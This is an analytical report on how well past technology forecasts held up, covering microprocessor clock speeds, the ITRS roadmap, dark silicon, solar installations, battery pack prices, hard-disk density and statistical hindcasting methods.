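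| Transistors, 2006 | 350 million | 291 million |
| Supply voltage, 2006 | Well below 1 volt | A little over 1 volt |

Yu's forecast of clock speed in 2006, made ten years ahead, was closer than almost anyone else's. But he had expected steady growth, at about 46% a year to 2000 and 28% a year after that. Actual speeds rose faster, reached about twice his forecast level in 2002, and then stayed flat while his forecast caught up. So Yu got the 2006 level nearly right without predicting the plateau. He did name power as an area "crying out for breakthrough thinking" and said that voltage would have to fall far below 1 volt, but that breakthrough never came.

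Yu also reviewed Intel's 1989 forecasts, which included processors with several CPUs working in parallel by 2000. In 1996 he reported that designers had instead built more parallelism into a single processor. Multicore chips arrived about five years later than Intel had forecast.

In a 2001 paper, Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, correctly identified power as the obstacle to faster chips but still made a very bad forecast. He extended the trends of the previous thirty years, with transistor counts and clock speeds doubling every two years, chips getting slightly larger, and voltage falling only a little. He credited these trends to a 1999 paper by Shekhar Borkar, another Intel engineer. If they continued, power would be "prohibitively large", and he concluded that "business as usual" would not work. Yet he ended by predicting that a processor in 2010 would have a billion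 transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. In 2010 Intel's fastest PC processors ran at under 4 GHz.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would have been to combine a billion transistors with a 20 GHz clock in one chip. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, ran at 1.5 GHz and 1.7 volts, and used about 55 watts. A billion transistors is 24 times as many, and 20 GHz is 13 times as fast. By 2010 transistors were about a quarter as long, so each had about a quarter of the capacitance. Power varies with the square of the voltage, so running at 1 volt instead of 1.7 multiplies it by 0.35. The chip would therefore use 24 × 13 × 0.25 × 0.35, or about 27, times as much power as the Pentium 4, which is about 1,500 watts. Gelsinger suggested using many of the extra transistors for memory, which he said needs only about a tenth as much power as logic. If four fifths of them were memory, the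 chip would still use over 400 watts.

Gelsinger could hold both views because his power calculation assumed that designers would change nothing. He then listed changes they could make, including several CPUs on one chip, larger memories, special-purpose circuits, and ways to switch between tasks while waiting for data. He seems to have assumed that these would save enough power for clock speeds to keep rising. Designers instead used the savings to add more cores.

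Gelsinger's own record probably mattered too. He was the lead author of the 1989 article whose clock forecast for 2000 had been too low by a factor of six, and his closing prediction refers back to it. He had learned that Intel's engineers beat bold forecasts. Reaching 20 to 30 GHz required growth of only 30 to 35% a year, well below the recent rate, so he had made some allowance for the power problem, but far too little.

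Under this report's scoring rules, the clock-speed forecast counts as a missed break. The warning about power is harder to score because it included neither a date nor the trend that would break.

### The industry's roadmap

More than a thousand scientists and engineers contributed to the ITRS, which looked 15 years ahead. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, describes the clock forecasts from the inside, as co-chair of the group that set them. Combined with Sandia's account, they look like this:

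| Editions | Projected clock growth per year | Limit that set the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2006 | About 18% | From 2001, at least 12 FO4 delays per cycle |
| 2007 to about 2011 | 8% | 130 watts per chip |
| From about 2012 | 4% | Power and leakage |

The early roadmaps were better than they look. The 1999 edition projected that clock growth would fall to less than half its historical rate and that clock speeds would reach 3.5 GHz in 2005, when Intel's fastest chip actually ran at 3.8 GHz. In 2001 the committee made an argument similar to that of Agarwal and colleagues, with a limit of 12 FO4 delays rather than 8, and concluded that clock speeds could now rise only as fast as transistors improved.

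The forecasts went wrong after 2004. Clock speeds had been flat for two years by 2006, but that year's forecast still had them growing almost 18% a year and reaching 20 GHz by 2012, according to Sandia. Intel's chips ran at about a fifth of that speed in 2012. Outsiders had already noticed a problem by 2006. A conference tutorial by DeBenedictis, Keyes and Kogge (2005) described the roadmap's power figures as "off track" and mentioned "some hint of clock rate problems".

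Earlier editions had mentioned heat as a reason to avoid very deep pipelines, but the committee did not list maximum power as a limit on clock speed until 2007. The delay is odd, since Intel had cancelled Tejas three years earlier and the physics had been in print since 1974. One explanation is that different groups wrote the chapters, and the clock forecast came from a model of gates and pipelines that had no term for power.

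The committee's most famous warning, the "red brick wall", was about shrinking transistors rather than clock speed. The name came from the red cells that mark unsolved problems in the roadmap's tables, and in 1999 the wall was at the 100-nanometre generation. The committee warned that it could block further scaling by 2005, and in 2001 moved the date up to 2003. One of the main worries was the insulator under the gate, which was becoming so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. But Intel was selling 90-nanometre chips by early 2004, and in 2007 it introduced a new insulating material that could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. The wall did not stop transistors from shrinking. The committee was right that something in the industry would break by about 2005, but what broke was the growth in clock speed, which the committee was still forecasting would be fast.

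### Were they forecasts at all?

Defenders of the roadmap usually say that its numbers were targets. The editions described them that way, especially the numbers in red cells. Companies that made insulators, lenses and design software used the numbers to decide what to develop, and a low target might have led them to stop trying.

Kahng reports that when the committee chose its 8% forecast in 2007, its members could see that real clock speeds were already flattening. They rejected a forecast of 0% because they thought it would stall the innovation in devices and circuits that other products needed. To keep power constant in the model, they added what Kahng calls a "magic" 5% annual reduction in how often the transistors switch.

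With clock speeds growing 8% a year, the group responsible for devices could also lower its target for growth in transistor speed from 17% to 13% a year, which made leakage easier to control. Even 13% later proved incompatible with the limits on leakage. Gropp shows that the roadmap's dates for shorter gates also slipped, by three years and then by five.

Robert Dennard was more cautious when a researcher asked him years later about the overoptimistic editions. He declined to say whether they reflected wishful thinking or hard facts, and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

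The defence holds for the 2007 edition, where one of the people responsible has explained the choice, but it is weaker for earlier editions. A committee that sets an ambitious target still has to list the obstacles, and until 2007 this one omitted the binding constraint on clock speed. Other people also used the numbers as forecasts, whatever the committee had meant by them. Kahng notes how often academic papers begin a claim with "According to the ITRS". The roadmap forecasts after 2004 therefore count as misses here, but they are poor evidence of what the best-informed engineers privately believed.

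### Dark silicon

Multicore chips shifted the power problem but did not solve it. Even with voltage and clock speed fixed, power per unit area rises by 40% each generation if every transistor is in use. On a fixed power budget, only 71% of the chip can be active after one generation and 51% after two. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, turned this into a forecast. From data on 152 processors, they worked out the best performance possible for a given power and area. They scaled those results down to 8-nanometre technology, using both the ITRS figures and a more conservative set, then searched for the best multicore design for 12 parallel programs. They limited the cores to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same as in a four-core Intel chip from 2008.

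"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) used projections from the ITRS, the semiconductor industry's roadmap, to predict that 21% of a chip would have to be dark, or powered off, at 22 nanometres in 2012, and over half at 8 nanometres. It predicted that average speed would rise 7.9-fold by 2024, compared with 32-fold if speed doubled every generation. Conservative scaling projections, which the paper considered more realistic, gave only a 3.7-fold rise. The best designs for ordinary processors typically had fewer than 64 cores.

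Power wasn't the only limit. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from N cores when a fraction p of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 1% of a program has to run in sequence, 64 cores make it only 39 times faster. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that 8 of their 12 programs would gain no more than tenfold even with practically unlimited power.

They also made the much bolder claim that if extra transistors stopped being useful, companies would stop paying for smaller ones, and Moore's law might end in as few as three to five years. That did not happen. Nvidia's largest graphics processor had about 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 208 billion in 2024, counting both pieces of silicon in the later chip.

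The speed forecast has been more accurate. A high-end PC processor of 2024 has 16 full-size cores, compared with four in 2008, and each is perhaps three times as fast. Perfectly parallel software might therefore run about 12 times as fast, and typical parallel software less. This estimate is rough, and the newer chip uses more power, but the result is much closer to 7.9 than to 32. PC processors have also stayed well below 64 cores. Some server chips have more, including a 192-core chip that AMD has sold since 2024, but that chip is rated at 500 watts.

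The percentages of dark silicon are hard to check, partly because designers found a better alternative to switching cores off. Within months of the forecast, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, argued for keeping more cores on at lower clock speeds, and chipmakers have largely done this. AMD's 192-core chip can run a core at 3.7 GHz but guarantees only 2.25 GHz when all of them are busy. The power limit therefore still applies, but most of the silicon runs slowly instead of being switched off. Hennessy (2020), in slides for a talk, still cited dark silicon as a reason why adding cores would stop being worthwhile, and dated the multicore era from 2005 to 2017.

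The forecast was furthest off for graphics processors. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected them to gain only 2.7-fold on the 12 programs, though they noted that a graphics task could use 4,864 cores with just 8% of the chip dark. Training neural networks also splits into thousands of parts, and companies wanted it enough to pay for more power and better cooling. Nvidia's 2024 chip uses about 1,000 watts, eight times the power budget that the 2011 study held fixed.

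## Solar panels, batteries and disk drives, 2000s to 2026

Like the dark silicon study, forecasts of solar power, batteries and disk drives depended on what the forecasters assumed would stay constant. They published figures years in advance, so we can check which of their assumptions turned out to be right.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios for how much solar capacity the world will install, in gigawatts (GW). Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has for years plotted these scenarios against actual installations. Each scenario starts at the latest real figure and stays roughly flat, and the next year's scenario starts higher and also stays flat. Hoekstra says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth*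 (2017) that every outlook since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

Annual solar installations rose from under 20 GW in 2010 to 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the IEA's 2018 outlook projected about 90 GW a year before growth resumed. The IEA answered its critics in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, on its website. It calculated that if growth continued at the recent rate of 27% a year, annual installations would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, and cited these figures as a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

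| GW installed in the year | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation at 27% a year from 2017 | 199 | 656 |
| 2018 outlook, main scenario | 90 to 100 | 90 to 100 |
| Built | 135 to 141 | Nearly 600 |

The 2020 figures come from the IEA and BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, as reported in PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The 2025 figure is an IEA estimate from October 2025, as reported in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

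Extrapolation was almost 50% too high for 2020, partly because installations in China fell in 2018. The outlook was slightly closer for that year. By 2025, extrapolation was only about 10% too high, while the outlook was too low by a factor of six.

Other forecasters also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but installations passed that level in 2020. Even Greenpeace, which had good reason to be optimistic, underestimated growth, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*.

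### What the agency held fixed

The IEA's main scenario in those years assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. The IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth. The combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India came to only about 70 GW a year, and even the IEA's scenario for strong climate action had about 120 GW a year in those places.

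The agency had other reasons for caution. Installing 2,100 GW in a year would mean building more than six times as much capacity as the world added in 2015 from all power sources. Solar panels all produce electricity at midday, so each new one is worth less as solar's share of supply grows. The IEA expected this to make solar in India less competitive with coal after 2030, even as panels got cheaper. It also pointed out that onshore wind installations had dropped for two years in a row even though costs had kept falling.

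These obstacles were real, but Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* found a contradiction in the scenario. Solar panels follow a learning curve, meaning that their unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, here 20 to 25%, with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 400 GW of solar at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for another 20 years would multiply that by six, or 2.6 doublings, and cut the cost of panels by about half. Yet in the scenario, annual sales stay flat despite the lower price. Koomey also asked why growth would stop if policy had caused it and the policies stayed in place.

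In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar by 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised the target to 105 GW. The IEA itself had called this a virtuous cycle of policy support and falling costs. Cheaper panels led governments to raise their targets, which made panels cheaper still. But the agency held policy fixed in its model, so the model left out the effect of falling costs on targets.

The IEA has long maintained that its scenarios are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of the main scenario up to a point, because governments did adopt stronger policies than it assumed. But the agency's market reports, which it does call forecasts, were also too low. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% within six months. The new forecast put annual solar installations above 160 GW by 2022, but the world installed well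 over 200 GW that year.

A review of every edition of the outlook from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were mostly far too low. If read as forecasts, the flat solar scenarios count as false alarms under the scoring used here. They shouldn't count as twenty separate ones, because the agency made the same assumption each time.

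The IEA is now predicting a plateau again. In October 2025 it cut its solar forecast and said installations would slow slightly between 2026 and 2028. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that installations average 540 to 650 GW a year in the two scenarios of the agency's 2025 outlook. Nobody can check this forecast yet. The agency's record is a reason to doubt it, but solar is now so large that another decade of 27% annual growth would mean installing over 6,000 GW in 2035.

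### Why panels kept getting cheaper

A causal model can also explain why a trend continues. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke the falling cost of solar panels into its parts. In simplified form, their starting point was

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (1,000 × efficiency × yield)

where the costs are per square metre of panel, 1,000 is the standard strength of sunlight in watts per square metre, efficiency is the share of that sunlight the panel turns into electricity, and yield is the share of production that works. A panel that costs $150 per square metre and is 15% efficient costs $1 per watt at perfect yield. If engineers raise the efficiency to 20%, it costs 75 cents per watt, because every other expense now buys more electricity.

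They then calculated how much each variable had contributed to the decline between 1980 and 2012. Efficiency contributed the most, about a quarter of the total. The rest came from many smaller changes, such as thinner silicon wafers, cheaper silicon and bigger factories. They also grouped the changes by cause. Research and development mattered most over the whole period, but after 2001 economies of scale became almost as important.

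This breakdown shows why no single limit was likely to stop the trend. An ordinary silicon cell can't exceed about 29% efficiency, and typical panels in 2012 were at about 15%, so efficiency gains could at most halve the cost again. But factories could keep growing as long as the market did, and manufacturers could keep using less silicon. An analyst who looked only at efficiency might have missed this and predicted a plateau. By contrast, when Moore made his 1975 forecast, a cause that had supplied half the growth had run out.

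Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik were explaining the past, so their work doesn't count as a forecast. But it supports Koomey's objection, because they found that policies to expand the market had lowered costs, mainly by encouraging private research and larger factories.

### A price floor for batteries

A learning curve has no lower limit, so if production keeps doubling, the predicted cost eventually falls below the cost of the raw materials. In *Learning only buys you so much*, Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019) tried to correct this for electric car batteries. They studied NMC lithium-ion batteries, whose cathode (positive electrode) contains nickel, manganese and cobalt.

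Let P be the price of a battery pack, M the cost of its active materials and V the cumulative production, with a zero marking the starting values. Their formula was

P = (P₀ − M₀) · (V/V₀)^b + M

so learning reduces only the part of the price above the cost of materials. They estimated that this part fell by 16.5% with each doubling of production, which makes b about −0.26. A second equation of the same form described the materials, whose cost fell by 3.5% per doubling towards the price of the metals in them.

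The model projected that NMC packs would cost $124 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2030, in 2017 dollars, with a range of $93 to $140 depending on metal prices. An ordinary learning curve fitted to the same data gave $77, and BloombergNEF had forecast $73. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that NMC packs were unlikely to reach $100, the price at which electric cars were expected to compete without subsidies.

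The model also gave a price of $143 for 2025, so it can be scored before 2030. The table compares the forecast with BloombergNEF's annual surveys. US consumer prices rose by about 31% from 2017 to 2025 and by about 34% from 2017 to 2026.

| Pack price per kWh | At the time | In 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Model, NMC packs, 2025 | | $143 |
| Survey, NMC packs, 2025 | $128 | $98 |
| Survey, all packs, 2025 | $108 | $82 |
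| Survey, LFP packs, 2025 | $81 | $62 |
| Survey, all packs, 2026 | $117 | $87 |
| Model, NMC packs, 2030 | | $124 |

(The 2025 survey figures are from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).)

The model's predicted price for 2025 was 46% too high even for NMC packs, the type of battery it described. These packs had already fallen below $100 in 2017 dollars, which Hsieh and colleagues had thought unlikely even five years later.

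### Which assumption failed

The usual explanation for cheap batteries is the switch to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes, which contain no nickel or cobalt. The switch matters because the cathode makes up about half the cost of a cell, according to a Volta Foundation breakdown. In the model, active materials alone cost about $66 per kWh by 2030. A complete LFP pack in 2026, including the factory's costs and profit, sold for the same amount in 2017 dollars.

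In 2019, Hsieh and colleagues described LFP as the cheaper option. Chinese manufacturers were then moving from LFP to NMC to give cars a longer range. The model assumed that this shift would continue, but the manufacturers moved back to LFP.

Chemistry explains only part of the error. The gap between the model's 2025 price and the average pack price was $61 in 2017 dollars, and it is still $45 for NMC packs alone. Much of the rest came from metal prices. The base case had cobalt rising by $13.30 per kilogram every year from about $25 in early 2016, which implies about $145 in 2025 and over $210 in 2030. In early 2025 cobalt was back near $25. Its price roughly doubled later that year when the Democratic Republic of Congo, the main producer, restricted exports, but it was still far below the forecast.

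This causal model therefore included a trend extrapolation, a straight line the researchers drew through a commodity price after removing the spikes they could attribute to politics. The forecast left out the tendency of high prices to bring new mines into production and to give manufacturers a reason to use less of the metal. Keeping metals at 2016 prices would have lowered the 2030 forecast by $31. If that effect grew evenly over time, it would account for about $20 of the $45 by 2025.

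Higher production and lower profit margins probably explain most of what is left. The model assumed that cumulative production would reach one million megawatt-hours by 2025, but carmakers bought nearly that much in 2024 alone (about half of it LFP). BloombergNEF also attributes the low prices of 2025 to "cut-throat competition" among Chinese factories that could make more cells than buyers needed. Such prices can rise again even if batteries cost the same to make.

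That may be what happened in 2026. BloombergNEF's latest survey, published on 1 December, found that average pack prices had risen by 5%, only the second increase since 2010. Prices rose by 23% for grid storage packs but only 2% for electric car packs. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to strong demand for storage, a tight supply of LFP cells, more expensive materials, American tariffs and new Chinese taxes. China cut its export rebate on batteries from 9% to 6% in April and introduced a 2% consumption tax in September, according to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (Lu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

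BloombergNEF had not expected this. A year earlier it had forecast a 3% fall to $105 for 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). In 2021 it had said prices could fall below $100 by 2024, as Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF* (2021) reported, but the 2024 average was $115.

Hsieh and colleagues also predicted that price declines would slow markedly between 2025 and 2030, and so far they have. Prices fell by 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, then rose in 2026. BloombergNEF's head of battery research said prices should keep falling, but more gradually (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). If the slowdown lasts, the forecast will have been right about the direction and date but mostly wrong about the cause, since cobalt and nickel had little to do with it. The predicted price floor looks wrong.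 For that forecast to come true, NMC packs would have to become about a quarter more expensive by 2030 than they were in 2025, after inflation. For an ordinary learning-curve forecast to come true, the average pack price would have to fall by only 3% a year from its 2026 level.

Cost floors based on materials can still be useful if the forecaster allows for changes in design. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) keeps minimum prices for materials but also models how the amount of each material a battery needs falls as engineers improve the cells.

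### Disk drives and Kryder's law

A hard disk stores data as magnetized patches on a spinning platter. Areal density, the number of bits per square inch, largely determines the price of storage. Density grew so steadily that people named the trend after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk manufacturer Seagate.

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year, which implied that a two-platter laptop drive would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40 in 2020. The drives of that type on sale in 2020 held 2 TB and cost around $60 to $80. Their capacity was one-twentieth of the forecast, and their price per terabyte was at least 30 times the forecast.

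| Year | Density (gigabits per square inch) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 | |
| 2006 | 133 | 54% |
| 2011 | 625 | 36% |
| 2016 | About 1,000 | 10% |

The break came around 2010 or 2011. IBM's storage engineers reported in 2013 that the company's data showed no change in density for two years. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn) put average growth over the eight years to 2016 at 14%.

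The cost per byte of disk storage began to fall more slowly in 2010, as David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, shows in *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (2016), on DSHR's Blog. That was before the floods in Thailand in late 2011, which put many disk factories out of action, nearly doubled prices, and were at first a reasonable explanation for the slowdown. By 2014 a byte cost more than seven times what it would have on the old trend.

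### Why small magnets forget

Each bit on a disk covers many magnetic grains. A reading head picks up their combined signal, which is too noisy if there are too few grains. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. If engineers halve every dimension, density rises fourfold and the volume of each grain falls to an eighth.

A grain keeps its direction of magnetization because an energy barrier stops it from flipping. The height of the barrier is K·V, where K depends on the material and V is the grain's volume. Heat jostles the grain, and the average time before it flips is

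τ = (1/f₀) · e^(KV / (k_B·T))

where f₀, roughly a billion per second, is how often heat gives it a chance to flip, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. If the barrier is 60 times k_B·T, the grain stays put for about 3.6 billion years. If an engineer halves its volume, it lasts about three hours.

The same exponential governs leakage in transistors. A material with a larger K, such as an alloy of iron and platinum, is more stable against heat, but its grains are also harder to flip, and writing heads can't produce a strong enough magnetic field to do it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this by warming a tiny spot with a laser just before writing. The spot then cools and holds its state.

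### Who saw the disk slowdown coming

In 2000, Thompson and Best of IBM made one of the best forecasts of a trend break in any of these cases. Their paper, *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, predicted trouble from thermal instability within five years and fundamental problems within ten. They expected progress to return to a slower rate, not to stop.

They also predicted the density at which it would happen. With simple shrinking, grains would become unstable at about 40 gigabits per square inch. Better materials, error correction and bit shapes could raise that to between 100 and 200. Perpendicular recording, which magnetizes the grains vertically, might multiply that by two to four, for a limit between 200 and 800. The industry adopted perpendicular recording in the mid-2000s, and growth slowed sharply after density reached 625 in 2011.

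Thompson and Best knew that this kind of forecast had a poor record. They listed earlier limits of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, called them "dismal failures", and noted that the best disks of 2000 were nearly a hundred times denser than the highest of these. They thought their own limit was different because it came from thermodynamics rather than engineering difficulties. They were right, and under the scoring used here they correctly predicted the break's direction, cause and approximate date.

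Kryder understood the physics well. *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (Kryder, 2006), a set of slides, shows perpendicular recording reaching its thermal limit at about 1,000 gigabits per square inch in about 2012. The slides still predict 14,000 by 2020, because Kryder expected HAMR to take over by 2014, followed by a technique that gives each bit its own manufactured island of magnetic material. One slide marks an earlier thermal limit as "broken". *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), also from Seagate, reuses the chart, with the 40% trend continuing past that limit. Beating one thermal limit may have made it easier for Seagate to assume that it would beat the next on schedule.

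Seagate repeatedly postponed HAMR. Its 2008 roadmap had HAMR replacing perpendicular recording in 2009. Rosenthal reported in *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), on DSHR's Blog, that Seagate now expected it in 2014 and its rival Western Digital in 2016. In 2016 Seagate was planning to ship it in 2017. Laboratories had used HAMR to record over a trillion bits per square inch by 2013, but making a head with a laser that survives years of heating, at a price people will pay for a disk drive, proved much harder. Seagate began volume production in 2024 with 3 TB per platter, a capacity Kryder's 2006 slides had projected for 2014.

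Rosenthal says he began predicting a slowdown just before the floods, earlier than most of the industry but about a year after the slowdown had begun. By 2013 both big manufacturers had cut their projections to about 20% a year, which was still too high.

Kryder and Kim's main question was whether anything would be cheaper per terabyte than disks by 2020, and they correctly predicted that nothing would be. But their study extended the disk trend, which then broke. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) reports that they also expected flash memory to reach technical limits before 2020 that would stop it from scaling. Instead, flash makers started stacking memory cells on top of one another, and density kept growing by about 33% a year.

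### What was different about disks

Of the causes that forecasters named in advance, only the thermal limit on disks turned out to be binding. This was partly because it came from physics, while the other limits came from policies and metal prices, which react to the trend. Governments raised their solar targets as panels got cheaper, and miners produced more cobalt when it was expensive, but the disk industry could not change k_B·T.

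Physics can't be the whole explanation, however, because the lithography limit of 1977 also came from a correct physical formula. How ready the alternatives are seems to matter as much. In 2019 factories were already making LFP batteries in large numbers, so carmakers could switch as soon as it saved them money. In 2006 nobody had sold a HAMR drive, and the 40% trend could continue only if one became cheap and reliable within eight years. A forecaster could have checked both facts at the time.

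The check is not foolproof. In 2000 perpendicular recording was also a laboratory technique with a long history of disappointment. Thompson and Best joked that its enthusiasts had little to show for their money except "scores of Ph.D. theses and a few thousand technical papers", but it reached the market about five years later. Thompson and Best had allowed for it as a possible factor of two to four, and their limit would otherwise have been too low.

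## Tests of forecasting methods across many technologies, 2010 to 2022

Testing a forecasting method on dozens of technologies at once makes it harder to pick only examples that favour extrapolation, such as solar panels and lithography, or count against it, such as disks and aircraft. Few researchers have done this well. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for articles published since 1990 that extrapolated technology trends and read 327 in full. Only 25 described their data and methods clearly and checked the forecasts against data not used in the fitting.

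### Six formulas for falling costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They had 10 to 39 years of inflation-adjusted unit costs for each. For each starting year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and recorded the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost.

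| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Wright's law, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

(Moore's law here has a wider meaning than usual, which is that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.)

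Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast erratically, a typical result of overfitting, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The choice among the other five formulas made little difference. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Wright's law and Moore's law did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then

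cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls 20% with each doubling. Cost then also falls by about 7% a year, and the data can't show whether production or the passage of time is responsible. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth of production speeds up or slows down, and Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such cases to separate them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size, so when one missed badly the other did too.

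This test also gave Wright's law some advantage. The law forecasts cost at a given level of production, and the hindcasts used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond S-curves* that S-curves forecast no better than simpler methods. S-curves were about as accurate as ARIMA, a standard statistical method for extending a series, and the researchers recommend ARIMA instead. Wagenvoort (2026) found in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, as Modis had, that standard fitting methods underestimate the curve's ceiling, sometimes even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

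### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast of this kind should be after a given number of years. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n

The shocks have standard deviation σ, and their effects are permanent. If a shortage raises this year's cost by 10%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

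The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it for h years from the latest value. The error has two sources. Future shocks accumulate, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute hσ². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of σ²/m, and the same mistake repeats for h years, which contributes h²σ²/m. Therefore

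variance of the error = σ²(h + h²/m).

Real errors were larger than this because a shock in one year tends to carry over partly into the next. Farmer and Lafond measured the carry-over with a parameter θ, which is zero if there is none. The formula becomes

variance of the error = σ² · [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(h + h²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested their formula for forecast errors with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, using only six years of past data to look up to 20 years ahead. The formula matched the size of the errors at all horizons when θ, the fraction of one year's random shock that carries over into the next, was set to 0.63. But they chose that value because it gave the best match, and most of the individual series suggested less carry-over. Some of the error attributed to carry-over may therefore have another cause, such as trend breaks.

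Their example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The logarithm of the price had a drift of −0.10 a year and a σ of 0.15, estimated from m = 33 yearly changes. For a forecast h = 10 years ahead, h + h²/m is 13.0. The simple formula gives a variance of 0.0225 × 13.0 = 0.29, and allowing for carry-over raises it to 0.53, which is a standard deviation of 0.73. The 95% band extends 1.96 × 0.73 = 1.43 either side of the forecast in logarithms. Since e^1.43 is about 4.2, the band runs from the forecast price divided by 4.2 to the forecast price multiplied by 4.2.

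The central forecast for 2023 was $0.82 × e^(−1.0), or 30 cents, with a band from 7 cents to $1.26. During 2023 Chinese export prices fell from roughly 23 cents to 13 cents, or about 18 to 10 cents in 2013 dollars. These prices were below the central forecast but inside the band.

But 82 cents, the 2013 price, is also within the band, so the forecast would still have counted as a success ten years later if solar prices had stopped falling in 2013. On these figures, a flat price would take about thirty years to leave the band. The band accurately reflects how uncertain the forecast is, but it is far too wide to test whether the trend has broken.

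Breaks are easier to see in technologies that improve quickly relative to their yearly scatter. The hard disk series has a drift of −0.58 and a scatter (σ) of 0.32, estimated from 20 years of data, so the forecast band four years ahead extends a factor of about six above and below the trend. Disk improvement slowed around 2010, and by 2014 a byte cost more than seven times what the old trend predicted, just outside the band. But faster technologies also tend to be less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, each additional percentage point of yearly improvement came with about three quarters of a point more scatter.

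Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain breaks, but argue that these are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. Their best evidence is that forecasts improved as they averaged over more past years, up to the maximum of 16 they tested. If trends had changed often, including older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this.

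### Experts and curves

These tests compare one kind of extrapolation with another. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) instead compared extrapolation with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, they took elicited forecasts for six energy technologies, made others by applying versions of Wright's law and Moore's law to the data available at various past dates, and checked both sets against 2019 costs.

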